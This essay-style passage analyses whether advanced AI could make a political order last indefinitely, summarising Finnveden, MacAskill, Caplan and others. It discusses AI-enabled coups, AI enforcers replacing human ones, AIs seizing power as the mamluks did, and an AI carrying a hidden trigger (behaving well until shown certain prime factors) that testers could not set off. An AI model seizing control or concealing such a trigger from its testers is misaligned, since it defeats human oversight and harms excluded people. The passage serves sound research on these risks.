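Caplan also doubts that better surveillance alone would keep a totalitarian regime in power for longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics inside the ruling party. Technology that exposed those sceptics or kept the leader alive would do more to preserve the regime. AIs in high office might be easier to check for hidden doubts than human officials, because inspectors could examine their internal workings and test copies of them.

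### Enforcement without willing insiders

Exclusionary orders used to need many willing enforcers, such as slave patrollers and villagers who boycotted outcastes. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even today's dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. This reliance spreads power through society, but advanced AI could replace all of these people.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could not seriously harm an automated order just by refusing to help. They would have to attack it, and an attack is easier to detect and punish than a refusal.

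Watching people would also become cheaper. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, to rent chips that could perform roughly as many calculations as a human brain. Renting that much computing power to watch each of 8 billion people all year would have cost about $700 trillion, or seven times what the world produced in 2022. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A decade of progress at those rates would cut the cost to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion.

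Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant order would need to watch everyone so closely. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling parts of space outside its control.

When thousands of people enforce a rule, a few always let violations pass, but they seldom all stop enforcing it on the same day. Thousands of copies of one AI would make fewer exceptions, but a single flaw could disable them all. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because a hack might do far more damage where power is centralised. Using several different AI designs could protect the order, but AIs with different designs might form factions.

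If the excluded group is all humans, or humans without a stake in AI, AI police would not belong to it. An order that excluded AIs would rely on members of the excluded group to police it. The sultans of medieval Egypt depended on mamluks, soldiers they had bought as slaves. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and took power. Humans who relied on AI police would run a similar risk unless they could reliably shape the AIs' goals.

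### How ten years could become a million

Rulers would not need to solve all these problems at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether an AI-centred order could last without end depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. In the table, a hypothetical government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in its first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before.

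| Risk in later periods | Chance of lasting about 10,000 years | Chance of lasting about 1.3 million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk per year as at the start | Almost zero | Almost zero | Zero |
| 10 percent in every period | 35% | 17% | Zero |
| Half the risk of the period before | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A government that merely kept the risk at 10 percent per period would eventually fall, but it would have a fair chance of lasting more than a million years. Outsiders waiting for it to end would get little comfort from knowing that it eventually would.

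MacAskill describes several ways to make power more secure. An AI could enforce a constitution, with backup copies in many places. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design citizens who sincerely supported the regime and so needed no policing.

MacAskill does not think any of this is certain. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that AI progress will begin to accelerate explosively within ten years at over 1 in 3. The essay predicts that the expected variance in the future's value, meaning how widely its possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, which would leave much still undecided in 2100.

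### Rivals, factions, errors and surprises

Finnveden and colleagues are "especially confident" that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stop changing. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens. But they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create the institution that enforces this stability.

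No totalitarian state has come close to that kind of dominance. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, calls it "a tall order" to control much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance and social change. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others. But MacAskill argues that if AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Caplan's doubt is more convincing if progress stays gradual, because rivals would have time to catch up.

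MacAskill also suggests that rivals could preserve their own systems side by side. They could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. Defenders have had such advantages before, as when nobles built castles, but attackers eventually overcame them. MacAskill thinks defenders might keep their advantage if the rivals were in different star systems.

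Rivalry between powers would not necessarily help an excluded group. If every power excluded the same group, its members would have nowhere to flee. Rivalry would then help them only if some power gained by freeing them, as Thebes did when it freed Sparta's helots.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson writes that values might stop changing either because one lasting power took over the world or because the most competitive values had spread everywhere. In the second case, nobody would have to decide whom to exclude, because the treatment of outsiders would depend on whether including them helped a society compete.

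Divisions among the rulers could also end an AI-centred order. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, however, that groups with different aims could jointly design AIs to enforce a compromise. Guive Assadi's argument relies on the fear of being excluded next, which these AIs would remove unless one group secretly made them loyal to itself.

Errors in the AIs' aims are a more basic problem. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about keeping AIs faithful than about storing goals or preventing disruption. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. For example, an AI might behave well until it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Testers could not calculate those factors, so they could not trigger the bad behaviour, though they might find the plan by examining the AI's internal workings.

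Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether AIs that had escaped human control could create a stable order. Their argument therefore applies more directly to an order in which some humans exclude other humans or AIs than to one in which AIs exclude all humans. AIs that seized power would still have to make sure their successors kept the same goals.

The hardest dangers to rule out are those that nobody has thought of. For an order to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending, from all causes combined, would have to average about 1 in 9.5 million a year. A ban on research would prevent some technical surprises but leave the order less able to deal with the rest. The order would also have to develop space travel eventually, because the expanding sun will end life on Earth.

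AIs might also fit much more history into each calendar year. If they think 1,000 times as fast as humans, and an order has a 0.1 percent chance of falling in each year that its AIs experience, it would last one calendar year on average. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, because of this speed, human leaders might have to make society far more stable just to keep their power and survive for the rest of their natural lives.

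Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He described an earlier attempt to defend the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it still relies on technology that nobody has built. It makes a good case that AI could greatly reduce the hazard rate, but a weaker one that the rate would fall to 1 in several million.

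### Which kind of order would last

The same methods could preserve an inclusive order. An AI that could stop humans from owning property for a million years could also protect everyone's property for that long. Finnveden and colleagues think democracy or basic rights may need some stability to survive in the long run.

In the past, inclusive orders had an advantage because they had no excluded group to guard against. Cheap automated policing would reduce that advantage. A democratic order also faces the risk that its voters will decide to exclude someone. To prevent this, it would have to make some rights impossible to remove by any vote, as Germany's constitution does with human dignity.

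A locked-in order could also preserve its founders' mistakes. MacAskill compares an AI that interprets a constitution to the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who could tell judges what they had meant. He also suggests that the liberal values of America's founders could last for an extremely long time if AIs enforced them. But Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write protected slavery. If an AI had enforced the founders' intentions from 1789, white Americans might have kept their liberties for ever while Black Americans remained slaves.

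AIs could lose from a similar bargain. A treaty that made today's laws permanent would protect human owners everywhere, but it would also keep AIs as property. If people later decided this was wrong, they might be unable to change it.

MacAskill would rather keep such questions open. His *Better Futures* (2025) describes "viatopia", a state of society with little risk of catastrophe, in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection could secure a longer one, just as ten years in power could secure twenty. Outsiders would have time to argue for their inclusion, but until they succeeded they would have less protection than under a permanent guarantee of rights.
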